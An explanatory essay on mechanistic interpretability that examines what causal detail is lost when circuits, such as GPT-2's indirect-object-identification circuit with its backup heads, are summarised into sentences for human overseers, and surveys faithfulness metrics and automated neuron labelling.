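# What is lost when a mechanistic circuit is compressed into a sentence for a human overseer

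## What a circuit is and how it becomes a sentence

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs, by taking the network apart and testing what the parts do. Much of this work looks for circuits, where a circuit is the subset of a network's parts, and the connections between them, that researchers think is responsible for one behaviour. A circuit can contain dozens of parts, each with its own measurements. Overseers, the people who decide whether to release, restrict or retrain an AI system, usually have to act on a sentence or two written by someone else rather than on those measurements.

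### From text to a next-word prediction

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The usual design is the transformer, a stack of similar layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, set it out in a few lines of algebra. At each position in the text the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds two things to it:

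new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score per token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Since layers add to the stream, a later part can reinforce or cancel what an earlier part wrote.

The attention output comes from attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads have recognisable grammatical roles. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that in BERT, an early language model, certain heads picked out the direct objects of verbs and others the determiners of nouns. Two heads can also work together as an induction mechanism. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the pair makes B the likely continuation.

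The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, units that each produce a single number. Neurons are easy to find but often hard to interpret, so many researchers look for features, meaning directions or units that respond to a recognisable property of the input or output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. Positing features involves assumptions. For example, sparse autoencoders, a common tool for extracting features, are built on the assumption that only a few features are active at once and that they combine by addition.

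### How researchers test for causes

A part of a model can be active, and even look meaningful, without affecting the answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how researchers treated pictures of attention patterns as explanations of behaviour until several studies found that drastically altering the patterns left the predictions unchanged. Interfering with the model while it runs gives stronger evidence about which parts affect the answer.

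Ablation means switching a part off, by setting its activity to zero or replacing it with an average over many inputs. Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a name. The researcher copies a part's activity from one run into the other, and if the prediction shifts, the part carries information about that detail. Steering means turning a part's activity up or down. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When they turned a group of neurons labeled "Dallas Texas" down to zero, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

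To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour is left. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. A common version takes the gap in logits between the right answer and a wrong one:

circuit faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit working ÷ gap in the full model) × 100

The score depends heavily on the details of the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the best-known circuit in the small language model GPT-2. The original researchers had reported a score of 87% for this circuit, but other reasonable ways of ablating gave scores above 100% or below zero.

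A clear example is a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a known program, so its algorithm is known. It computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the program, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. If the researcher instead patches in activity from a different input, the positions stay the same and the program still works, so the connection doesn't count. The network and task are identical in both tests, but the "true" circuit differs, so a list of the parts that matter is incomplete without the test that produced it.

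### The chain of reductions

Turning a model into a sentence takes several steps, and each one discards something. The steps are easy to see in the pipeline that Arora and colleagues built, because software carries out most of them. It starts with the whole model and keeps only the neurons whose estimated influence on the answer passes a threshold. The result is the circuit, in the form of an attribution graph (a diagram of what influenced what). The software then sorts the neurons into groups and averages the measurements within each group. One language model proposes labels for the groups, another scores them, and a third condenses the best descriptions into a short summary. A person can then write the sentence "The model recalls which state the city is in, then recalls that state's capital."

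The threshold removes weak influences, including any that would have a significant combined effect. Averaging hides differences between neurons in the same group. Labeling replaces numbers with words, and by the last step a reader can no longer tell which words rest on strong measurements and which on weak ones. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that much of the work of making a circuit legible remains after it has been found and verified.

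Circuit faithfulness measures how well the circuit matches the model, and summary fidelity measures how well the sentence matches the circuit. The two are easy to confuse, but either can be high while the other is low. Suppose a circuit reproduces all of a behaviour by pushing down the wrong answer. If someone writes that it pushes up the right answer, the sentence is false even though circuit faithfulness is 100%. Now suppose a circuit reproduces only 30% of a behaviour and someone describes it accurately. Summary fidelity is perfect, but a reader who takes the sentence as an account of the model is missing most of what the model does. *Query Circuits* (2025) acknowledges that its own method can lose information at both stages, because circuits may omit important computations and the features used to interpret them may be unfaithful or carry several meanings.

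Researchers can measure the first gap much better than the second because they can run a circuit but not a sentence. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) gives this as a reason for describing attention heads with short programs. Unlike a natural-language description, a program can replace the head inside the model while the researcher watches what happens to the output. Researchers also have no agreed reference to compare a sentence with because, as Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) point out in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, the field has no shared formal representation of what circuits compute.

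The usual circuit score compares outputs, but a sentence about a circuit is nearly always a claim about the steps that produce them. Even a good score therefore doesn't establish that the sentence is correct, because two procedures can give the same outputs through different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it behavioural faithfulness when an explanation and a model give the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness when their intermediate steps match too.

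### Six kinds of causal detail

An overseer who wants to act on a sentence about a circuit may need any of six kinds of causal detail, and a writer can keep or lose each independently.

1. Which parts act. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces grammatical agreement to 18 neurons and a single attention head. "The model keeps track of the subject" may be a fair gloss, but it gives an engineer nothing to switch off.
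2. The direction of the effect. Some parts hold an answer down. In the Dallas example, zeroing a group whose label amounted to "not southern capitals" raised "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%.
3. The size of the effect. The "Dallas Texas" group was worth almost 44 percentage points, while most other groups, removed one at a time, barely changed the top answers. "Contributes to the answer" would be true of both.
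4. The inputs on which the claim holds. Miller and colleagues found that the GPT-2 circuit matched the full model on average and missed badly on many individual prompts. The agreement circuit did better on this count, with similar scores on sentence structures that the researchers had not used to find it.
5. Backups that take over. McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer in a model with 7 billion parameters and saw a later attention layer increase its effect on the answer, partly making up the loss.
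6. Whether anyone tested the claim by intervention. "The head attends to the name" reports an observation, and "removing the head changes the answer" reports an experiment. The word "because" can cover either.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a toy case

Two measures pick up a good part of this. They come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for systems that classify text and highlight the snippets supporting their verdict. Sufficiency measures whether the snippets alone are enough for the same verdict, and comprehensiveness measures how much the verdict suffers without them. Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, carried both over to circuits by putting the parts that a sentence cites in place of the snippets:

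sufficiency = summed contributions of the cited parts ÷ output of the intact model

comprehensiveness = 1 − (output with the cited parts removed ÷ output of the intact model)

"Output" here means whatever quantity the researchers are tracking, usually a logit gap. Both results are shares, and higher is better. The scale and direction vary between papers, so they are worth checking before comparing results. In ERASER's original version, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains, sufficiency is a change in the model's confidence, and lower is better. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reversed the sign, so a faithful explanation must score high on both measures.

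The agreement circuit comes close to that. Its 18 neurons and one head are 83% sufficient, compared with 88% for the whole region of the model under study. Their necessity, a measure similar to comprehensiveness, is 78%. With scores like these, removing the cited parts has most of the effect a reader would expect.

The two measures can also give completely different results. For example, a network might have two paths to the same output. Path A supplies 3 units. Path B supplies nothing while A is working, and 2.5 units once A is removed.

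| Condition | Output |
|---|---|
| Both paths in place | 3.0 |
| A removed | 2.5 |
| B removed | 3.0 |
| Both removed | 0 |

Suppose a researcher studies the intact network and writes that "A causes the output." The sentence is fully sufficient, since A supplies all 3 units. But 2.5 units remain when A is removed, so the sentence's comprehensiveness is 1 − 2.5/3, or about 17%. An overseer who read the sentence and had A removed to eliminate the output would find five-sixths of it still there.

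Studying the intact network more carefully, one part at a time, would not have helped, because removing B alone changes nothing, just like removing a part with no function. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove the general point that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant part can be identical on every measurement of single parts in the intact model. They instead ablate each candidate twice, once with the main parts present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. B's effect grows from 0 to 2.5 units, while an irrelevant part's effect stays at 0.

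The toy numbers are plausible. In the GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence with the right name, Gong and colleagues report that ablating the three main heads reduced a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, about 11%, because eight known backup heads compensated. Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for many heads in the later layers of several models, though the repair was imperfect.

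Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that such backups are dormant. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that the compensating part always responds to the main part's signal by opposing it, and that ablation ends this opposition instead of switching on a backup. They tested this on a true-or-false task in four models, varying the signal in steps, or doses, instead of deleting it. Of 81 downstream units, 68 responded to the dose in a reliably linear way; 52 of those opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at doses in between fairly well.

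The difference matters to an overseer who wants to weaken A without removing it. Suppose the overseer halves A's output to 1.5 units. If B is a switch that stays off until A fails, the total output drops to 1.5. If B is a counterweight that rises in proportion as A falls, it supplies 1.25 units, and the total is 2.75. "B takes over when A fails" would then be a good guide to removing A but a poor guide to weakening it. The evidence for counterweights is fairly strong within these models' natural range of activity. Beyond that range the response levels off, and the researchers chose components with a readable connection to words for true and false, so the proportions may not carry over to other components.

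### Why leaving things out is not itself a fault

"A causes the output" can be a good explanation even though it leaves out B, because every explanation leaves out nearly everything. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller (2017) reviewed work from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other, and found that they rarely expect a complete cause. One story of a fatal car accident contains more than 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs, but people pick out only one or two to explain the accident. When asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, people mention the faulty seals and leave out the oxygen in the atmosphere.

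Tim Miller gives an example close to the toy case. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and carries either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, even when they know which mutation the beetle had, because the other mutation would have had the same effect. Path A resembles the mutation the beetle happened to have.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* contrasts two philosophers' views on how much detail a good explanation needs. Carl Craver criticized a model of the nerve impulse as a "mechanism sketch" because it left out how the channels in the cell membrane open and close, though he accepts that there are often good practical reasons to omit details. Michael Strevens would leave out every influence that makes no difference to whether the event happens, so an explanation of why a window broke wouldn't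 include the path of each splinter.

Strevens's test suits overseers well, provided they first decide which outcome a cause must make a difference to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right level of precision depends on what the reader wants to do. A crude intervention may need only a rough account, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much finer one. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) likewise allows that an incomplete set of causes can still inform a particular person for a particular purpose. If nobody is going to alter the model, an overseer who only wants early warning of the output can monitor A and ignore B. But if the overseer plans to remove A, a sentence that omits B leaves out the fact that determines whether the plan will work.

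## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 and its one-sentence summary

The toy network with a hidden second path has a real counterpart in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit this model uses to complete a sentence with the right name. Researchers have re-examined this circuit more than any other, so we have an unusual amount of evidence for checking a one-sentence summary of it, even though the result is old and the model is tiny by current standards.

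### From the repeated name to the answer

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which "Mary" correctly completes. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

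A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 of its 144 attention heads. They found the heads with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes what one part sends to another along chosen routes only. They worked backwards from the output, but the circuit is easier to follow forwards. (Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.)

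1. Three duplicate-token heads work at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and record where it was.
2. Four induction heads find the same place by another route. Two previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went".
3. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) work at the last word, "to". They collect the repetition signal from the second "John" and pass it to the name movers, which then attend less to "John".
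4. Three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, also work at "to". They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it towards the output.

The simple procedure leaves out the other ten heads. Two of them, the negative name movers, attend to a name and lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the penalty in training when they are wrong. The two heads also overlap in function. The circuit's margin was 3.13 with one removed, 3.27 with the other removed, and 4.07 with both removed.

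The remaining eight are backup name movers. The researchers discovered them when they knocked out all three name movers to check for any they had missed. The margin fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. "Backup" is a loose label, since four of the eight behave much like name movers, but two attend equally to both names and two attend mainly to "John". The number eight depends on a cutoff that the researchers call arbitrary.

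They also tested what the S-inhibition heads pass on. The signal could identify the repeated name ("avoid John") or its place in the sentence ("avoid the fourth word"). By patching in signals from prompts where one or both were wrong, they arrived at an approximate formula:

margin ≈ 2.31 × place signal + 0.99 × name signal

The name and place signals each count as +1 when correct and −1 when inverted, and the name signal counts as 0 when it concerns an unrelated name. When the name signal was correct but the place signal was inverted, the measured margin was −0.99, so the model favoured "John". GPT-2 small mostly avoids whichever name is in a particular place, and only secondarily avoids a particular name.

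### How well the circuit passed its own tests

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit. To test faithfulness, they replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit with its average over prompts containing three different names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin.

A circuit is complete if it and the full model respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. This held when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But a search for the worst cases found sets for which the two margins differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them. The last test is minimality, which requires that every head be needed. Removing any one of the 26 heads changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value once the researchers had removed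 a suitable set of other heads, so every head contributes, though some contribute very little.

A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backups and no negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. The smaller circuit therefore scores better on faithfulness, and only the completeness test showed what it lacked. Anyone who uses faithfulness scores to decide which parts to mention will tend to leave out the backups.

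Even the longer list, of 26 heads, is incomplete. The researchers left every MLP layer on when they tested the circuit. When they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, the margin fell to −1.1. The heads therefore depend on MLP layers that the circuit doesn't describe.

### What "it copies the name that is not repeated" leaves out

That phrase is the usual summary of the circuit. It correctly describes the output more than 99% of the time on prompts like these. But it nearly restates the task, and someone could write it without looking inside the model. It omits most of the six kinds of causal detail.

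| Kind of detail | What the researchers found | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts act | 26 attention heads in seven classes | No |
| Direction of the effect | Some heads raise "Mary", some lower it, and some steer attention away from "John" | Only the copying |
| Size of the effect | A margin of 3.56, with place counting for over twice as much as name | No |
| Inputs on which it holds | 15 templates in which only one name recurs | Only by implication |
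| Backups | Eight heads that largely make up for the loss of the name movers | No |
| Test by intervention | Patching and knockouts | No |

Leaving the backup heads out of the summary would matter most to an overseer who wanted to disable the behaviour. An overseer told that "it copies the name" might remove the heads that do the copying, which leaves about 95% of the margin in place. The S-inhibition heads would be a much better target. Removing all four from the isolated circuit cut its margin to 0.24, and removing a whole class of heads generally had similar effects in the circuit and in the full model. The summary "It steers attention away from the repeated name" would direct an overseer to these heads, and it is no longer than the usual one.

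### Machine-written sentences about the same circuit

Mahale automated the step from circuit to sentence. The study used 50 prompts, made from 25 pairs of names and two templates. For each prompt Mahale made a corrupted version with the names swapped, copied one head's activity at a time from the normal run into the corrupted run, and measured how much of the right answer came back:

effect of a head = (patched margin − corrupted margin) ÷ (normal margin − corrupted margin)

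The normal margin averaged 3.36 and the corrupted margin −3.53. The six heads with the largest effects were 9.9 (17.4%), 8.10 (12.3%), 7.3 (10.3%), 10.6 (8.9%), 9.6 (6.3%) and 10.0 (6.2%), for a total of 61.4%.

The pipeline then produced two kinds of sentence. For the Mary and John prompt, a fixed template attributed "Mary" to heads 9.9 and 9.6, which "attend to it with high attention, copying the indirect object". A language model given the measurements wrote that head 9.9 "attends to Mary with 66.5% attention while giving John only 7.0%" and credited that head with "identifying Mary as the indirect object recipient".

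Mahale scored the six heads on sufficiency and comprehensiveness and combined the two scores into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. Two other sets of six heads served as baselines.

| Six heads chosen by | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effect (the circuit) | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Attention pattern | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| Random choice | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

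Mahale attributes the gap between 100% and 22% to backup mechanisms, which fits what Wang and colleagues found. The results for random heads, in the bottom row, are harder to explain. They score almost as well as the circuit on F1, so that score barely distinguishes a researched explanation from a random one. They also score better on comprehensiveness, which means that removing six arbitrary heads did more damage than removing the six that supposedly matter most.

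The circuit's clear advantage is its sufficiency of 100%, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Sufficiency is supposed to be the summed contributions of the cited heads divided by the normal margin, yet the heads' effects sum to 61.4%. The numbers could fit if the effects are shares of the whole distance from −3.53 to 3.36, which is 6.89 logits. The heads would then contribute 4.23 logits, or 126% of the normal margin, and if the software capped scores at 100%, every prompt could score exactly 100%. Mahale does report zero spread across the 50 prompts, but the paper mentions no cap, and a capped score wouldn't show that six heads produce the whole effect. This reading also doesn't explain the random heads' sufficiency of 46.7%. If all 144 heads share 100% of the effect, six random ones should account for about 4% of it on average, which is hard to turn into 46.7% sufficiency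 without a very lucky draw.

These scores also apply to a fixed set of six heads, whereas one example sentence mentions only two heads and the other only one. By Mahale's measurements, the two heads account for 23.7% of the effect and the single head for 17.4%. The study gives no causal score for the sentences a reader would see.

A separate "quality" score does apply to the sentences, with marks for naming specific heads, giving attention percentages, stating the prediction, and mentioning each of the two names. The language model's sentences scored 99% and the templates 60%, mainly because the templates left out percentages and the wrong name. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so the false statement that head 9.9 predicts "Mary" by copying "John" with 66.5% attention would get full marks.

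The language model's example is misleading in two ways. First, GPT-2 identifies John as the repeated name mostly in components before head 9.9, which copies whatever the S-inhibition heads leave it to attend to. Second, the word "because" presents 66.5% as a cause, but it is an observed attention weight. The example omits the measured causal effect, 17.4%. A fluent description of this circuit is also weak evidence that a language model can read circuits, because *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe this one from memory.

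Comprehensiveness varied a lot between prompts and fell below 15% on about a third of them. Mahale sorts these failures into three types. In distributed computation, many heads contribute a little and no small set dominates. In the case of a missing cited head, a top contributor on that prompt isn't among the six fixed heads that the explanation cites. Head 10.10, a backup name mover in the original study, appeared in 82% of the failures. In redundant activity, a head is active but adding it to the explanation doesn't improve coverage. Head 10.10 also seems to fit this type, since adding it lowered F1 from 36.0% to 34.4%.

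Mahale found a correlation of only 0.009 between the model's confidence and the comprehensiveness of explanations. This gives an overseer good reason not to treat confidence as a sign that an explanation is more complete, but it doesn't establish that the two are unrelated. With 50 prompts, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.29. The prompts were also nearly identical, and the model answered all of them correctly.

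### Prompts in which both names recur

"The name that is not repeated" refers to nothing if both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues looked for a weakness in such cases by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%. An overseer could therefore use the summary to see where to expect trouble, but it doesn't explain why the model still gets more than three-quarters of the prompts that repeat both names right.

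Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, took up that question with similar prompts, on which the model favoured the right name about 89% of the time. They compared the full model with the isolated circuit:

| Prompt | Full model's margin | Circuit's margin | Circuit faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, "John" twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
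| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

On prompts where its stated procedure should fail, the circuit does far better than the full model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit is tested. To isolate it, researchers replace the activity on every route outside the circuit with its average, and the only route left into the duplicate-token heads starts from the second "John". These heads can then detect only John's repetition, which happens to indicate the correct answer. In the full model they also detect Mary's repetition, and the two signals compete.

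New circuits for the altered prompts used the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 extra connections from the repeated "Mary", so the list of parts still applied. The procedure failed because name order affects the outcome when both names recur. One previous-token head attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that is the right name. An engineer with the list of heads would still know where to look, but an overseer with only the sentence would have no basis for predicting the outcome.

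### The ablation sets the question

This circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on the ablation. Miller and colleagues found that the test closest to the original hypothesis, which cuts individual connections at the specified words, gave a median score well above 100%. Smaller choices also affected the score. It was higher when the correct name came second in the sentence than when it came first, and it changed when the researchers averaged the percentages for each prompt instead of calculating one percentage from the averages.

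As with the tiny compiled transformer, the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting activity outside the circuit to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes the test must include the components that make the model output a name. Replacing that activity with its average over other prompts with names preserves this information, so the circuit only has to select between the two names. The summary "It copies the name that is not repeated" describes only this selection, but an overseer could easily think it also explains why the model outputs a name.

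A circuit can score well overall and still fail to reproduce most of the model's errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the circuit at 0.956 when they replaced other heads' activity with averages, 0.644 when they took it from a different prompt, and 0.906 when they optimized the replacement values to match the full model. They then separated the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right from the 884 in 100,000 that it gets wrong. With averaging, the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right and 15.2% of those it gets wrong. On most of the model's errors, the circuit gives the right answer. Circuits found by automated methods reproduced between 11% and 42% of the errors with the same averaging, so the problem isn't unique to this circuit.

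Zhang and colleagues next looked for what the circuit was missing. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a word position raised the share of errors reproduced on new prompts from 14% to 75%, while the figure for correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Similar random additions reached 41% at most. Some of the added heads carry information about the object that John gives. When the researchers replaced this information in the extended circuit with what the word "snack" would have supplied, 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors became correct answers. Whether John gives a bone or a snack can therefore determine which name is predicted. These cases are rare, the result comes from one extension of one circuit, and the researchers don't know which property of the object matters. But an overseer investigating a wrong answer is dealing with such a case, and the usual summary would give them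 no reason to look at the object.

### One task, several circuits

Wang and colleagues looked for one circuit behind all their prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a circuit for each prompt, and in GPT-2 small these circuits fell cleanly into two groups according to name order. Name mover 9.9 works in both groups but receives different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. When the right name comes first, as in the Mary and John prompt, this cue doesn't help, and the model relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive, but the grouping doesn't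 depend on them.

For some prompts, "it copies the second name of the pair" may be closer to the mechanism than the usual summary. Mahale's sentences could not have reflected this, because both templates put the correct name first. The split did not carry over to Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, where Franco and colleagues found that circuits grouped by the wording of the prompt instead.

Larger changes to the prompts have larger effects. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of the prompts worked on another. The versions differed in the number of people, the grammar, and whether the prompt used names or single letters. In GPT-2 small, circuits transferred in only one direction for six of the seven pairs of versions, and in neither direction for the other pair.

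A high faithfulness score doesn't show whether a circuit contains more than one mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. Circuits found on either task alone did badly on the other, but the mixed data yielded a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as good as the circuits found on each task alone. Someone asked to summarize that circuit in a sentence would look for one mechanism, although it contains at least two.

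Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, go further and argue that a task has no unique circuit. They searched GPT-2 for a subnetwork that completes names correctly, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two subnetworks have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. With everything else set to zero, each ranks the right name above the wrong one every time. When either one is removed, the rest of the network does no better than chance, at about 46%. Both subnetworks therefore look sufficient and necessary for the task.

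Chen and colleagues distinguish this from backup heads, which take over only after damage, and believe that the alternatives coexist in normal operation. The evidence for coexistence is weaker because their method optimizes subnetworks to do the task in isolation. It found one with just three connections, so some of these subnetworks may solve the task in ways that the intact model doesn't rely on. The result does show that good scores cannot establish that a circuit is the only one, so such tests don't justify calling it "the circuit for this task". An overseer who plans to remove a circuit needs to see what the full model does without it.

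## Labels for single neurons and features

The usual summaries of the GPT-2 circuit depend on labels such as "name mover", which researchers wrote by hand after experimenting on the heads. Writing labels by hand is feasible for 26 heads, but GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family, has 307,200 neurons, and researchers can extract millions of features from newer models. Language models therefore write most labels, and any mistakes in those labels carry over into the sentences people write about circuits using them.

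### How a language model writes and scores a label

Most later work builds on a method from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It involves a subject model, which is the one under study (GPT-2 XL), an explainer that writes the label and a simulator that tests it (both GPT-4). Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

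1. Researchers run 50,000 text excerpts through the subject model and keep the 20 on which a neuron is most active.
2. The explainer sees excerpts from this set, with the neuron's activity on each token, and writes a short description.
3. The simulator sees only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activity on each token.
4. Researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

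The correlation is the simulation score. If p is the predicted activity on a token, a is the real activity, and p̄ and ā are their averages, then:

simulation score = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) ÷ √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²]

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activity, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. For a small example, take a hypothetical neuron from Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. It is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". With invented activity values, the simulator's predictions might compare like this:

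| Token | Predicted | Real |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10 | 6 |
| 2001 | 10 | 0 |
| pizza | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 5 and 1.5, so the top of the fraction is 22.5 − 7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 30. The bottom is √(100 × 27), or about 52, which gives a score of 0.58. If the text had contained "2000" twice and "2001" not at all, the score would be a perfect 1, although the label would be just as wrong. Predicting 10 where the real value is 6 would not lower the score, because correlation ignores scale.

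OpenAI, which published the work, reported that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, though over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. GPT-4's labels were worse than human ones, and scores fell as the model being explained got larger. In one layer the average was 0.147, even on a mix of random and top-activating text. Bills and colleagues then searched that layer for directions easier to describe by repeatedly writing a label and adjusting the direction to fit it. Labels for these directions averaged 0.718. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from using neurons as the unit, which is one reason later researchers have preferred to label features.

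### What the top excerpts leave out

The explainer works from the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, but most of the neuron's effect may come from inputs that activate it less. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of an image classifier one at a time and measured the effect on the classifier's accuracy and loss. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 1.5% of its total effect. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

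A neuron can also respond to different things at different levels of activity. One neuron responded strongly to snow and skiing but weakly to dog-like animals, so the label "skiing" would describe its top images fairly well but not the rest. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing neurons with weighted lists of concepts instead, such as one that begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". When they replaced a neuron's activity with predictions from its description, these lists scored more than three times as high as existing labels. Their results are for image models, and the proportions may differ in language models.

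Simulation scores also don't measure what a neuron does to the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron active on periods, which might make the model capitalize the next word or might help count sentences. The label "active on periods" would be accurate in both cases, but an overseer who switched the neuron off would see different results.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

The top excerpts also depend on which text researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences from four datasets by how strongly they activated neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the Q&A site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things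 out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each dataset alone would have supported a confident label. An overseer who monitored this neuron to detect questions about songs could get false alarms from articles about the Second World War.

To check how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating groups, compared with 14% of the random groups. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

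Random directions in BERT's activation space showed patterns just as often as neurons did, in 82% of groups. A clear theme in the top excerpts is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a particular neuron to represent that theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues think the main cause is geometric. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together in the space, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic, which changes with the dataset.

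Some neurons seem to have a meaning that carries over between datasets. The researchers looked for words that became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity rose. They found this pattern in 27% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, but in only 7.4% in both.

A high average score on automatic tests of feature labels doesn't show that the labels describe anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extracted features from trained models of many sizes and from versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the usual scores were similar for both.

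### False positives, false negatives and causal effect

A label can be wrong by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, uses the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Two measures separate these errors:

precision = inputs that match the label and activate the neuron ÷ all inputs that match the label

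recall = inputs that match the label and activate the neuron ÷ all inputs that activate the neuron

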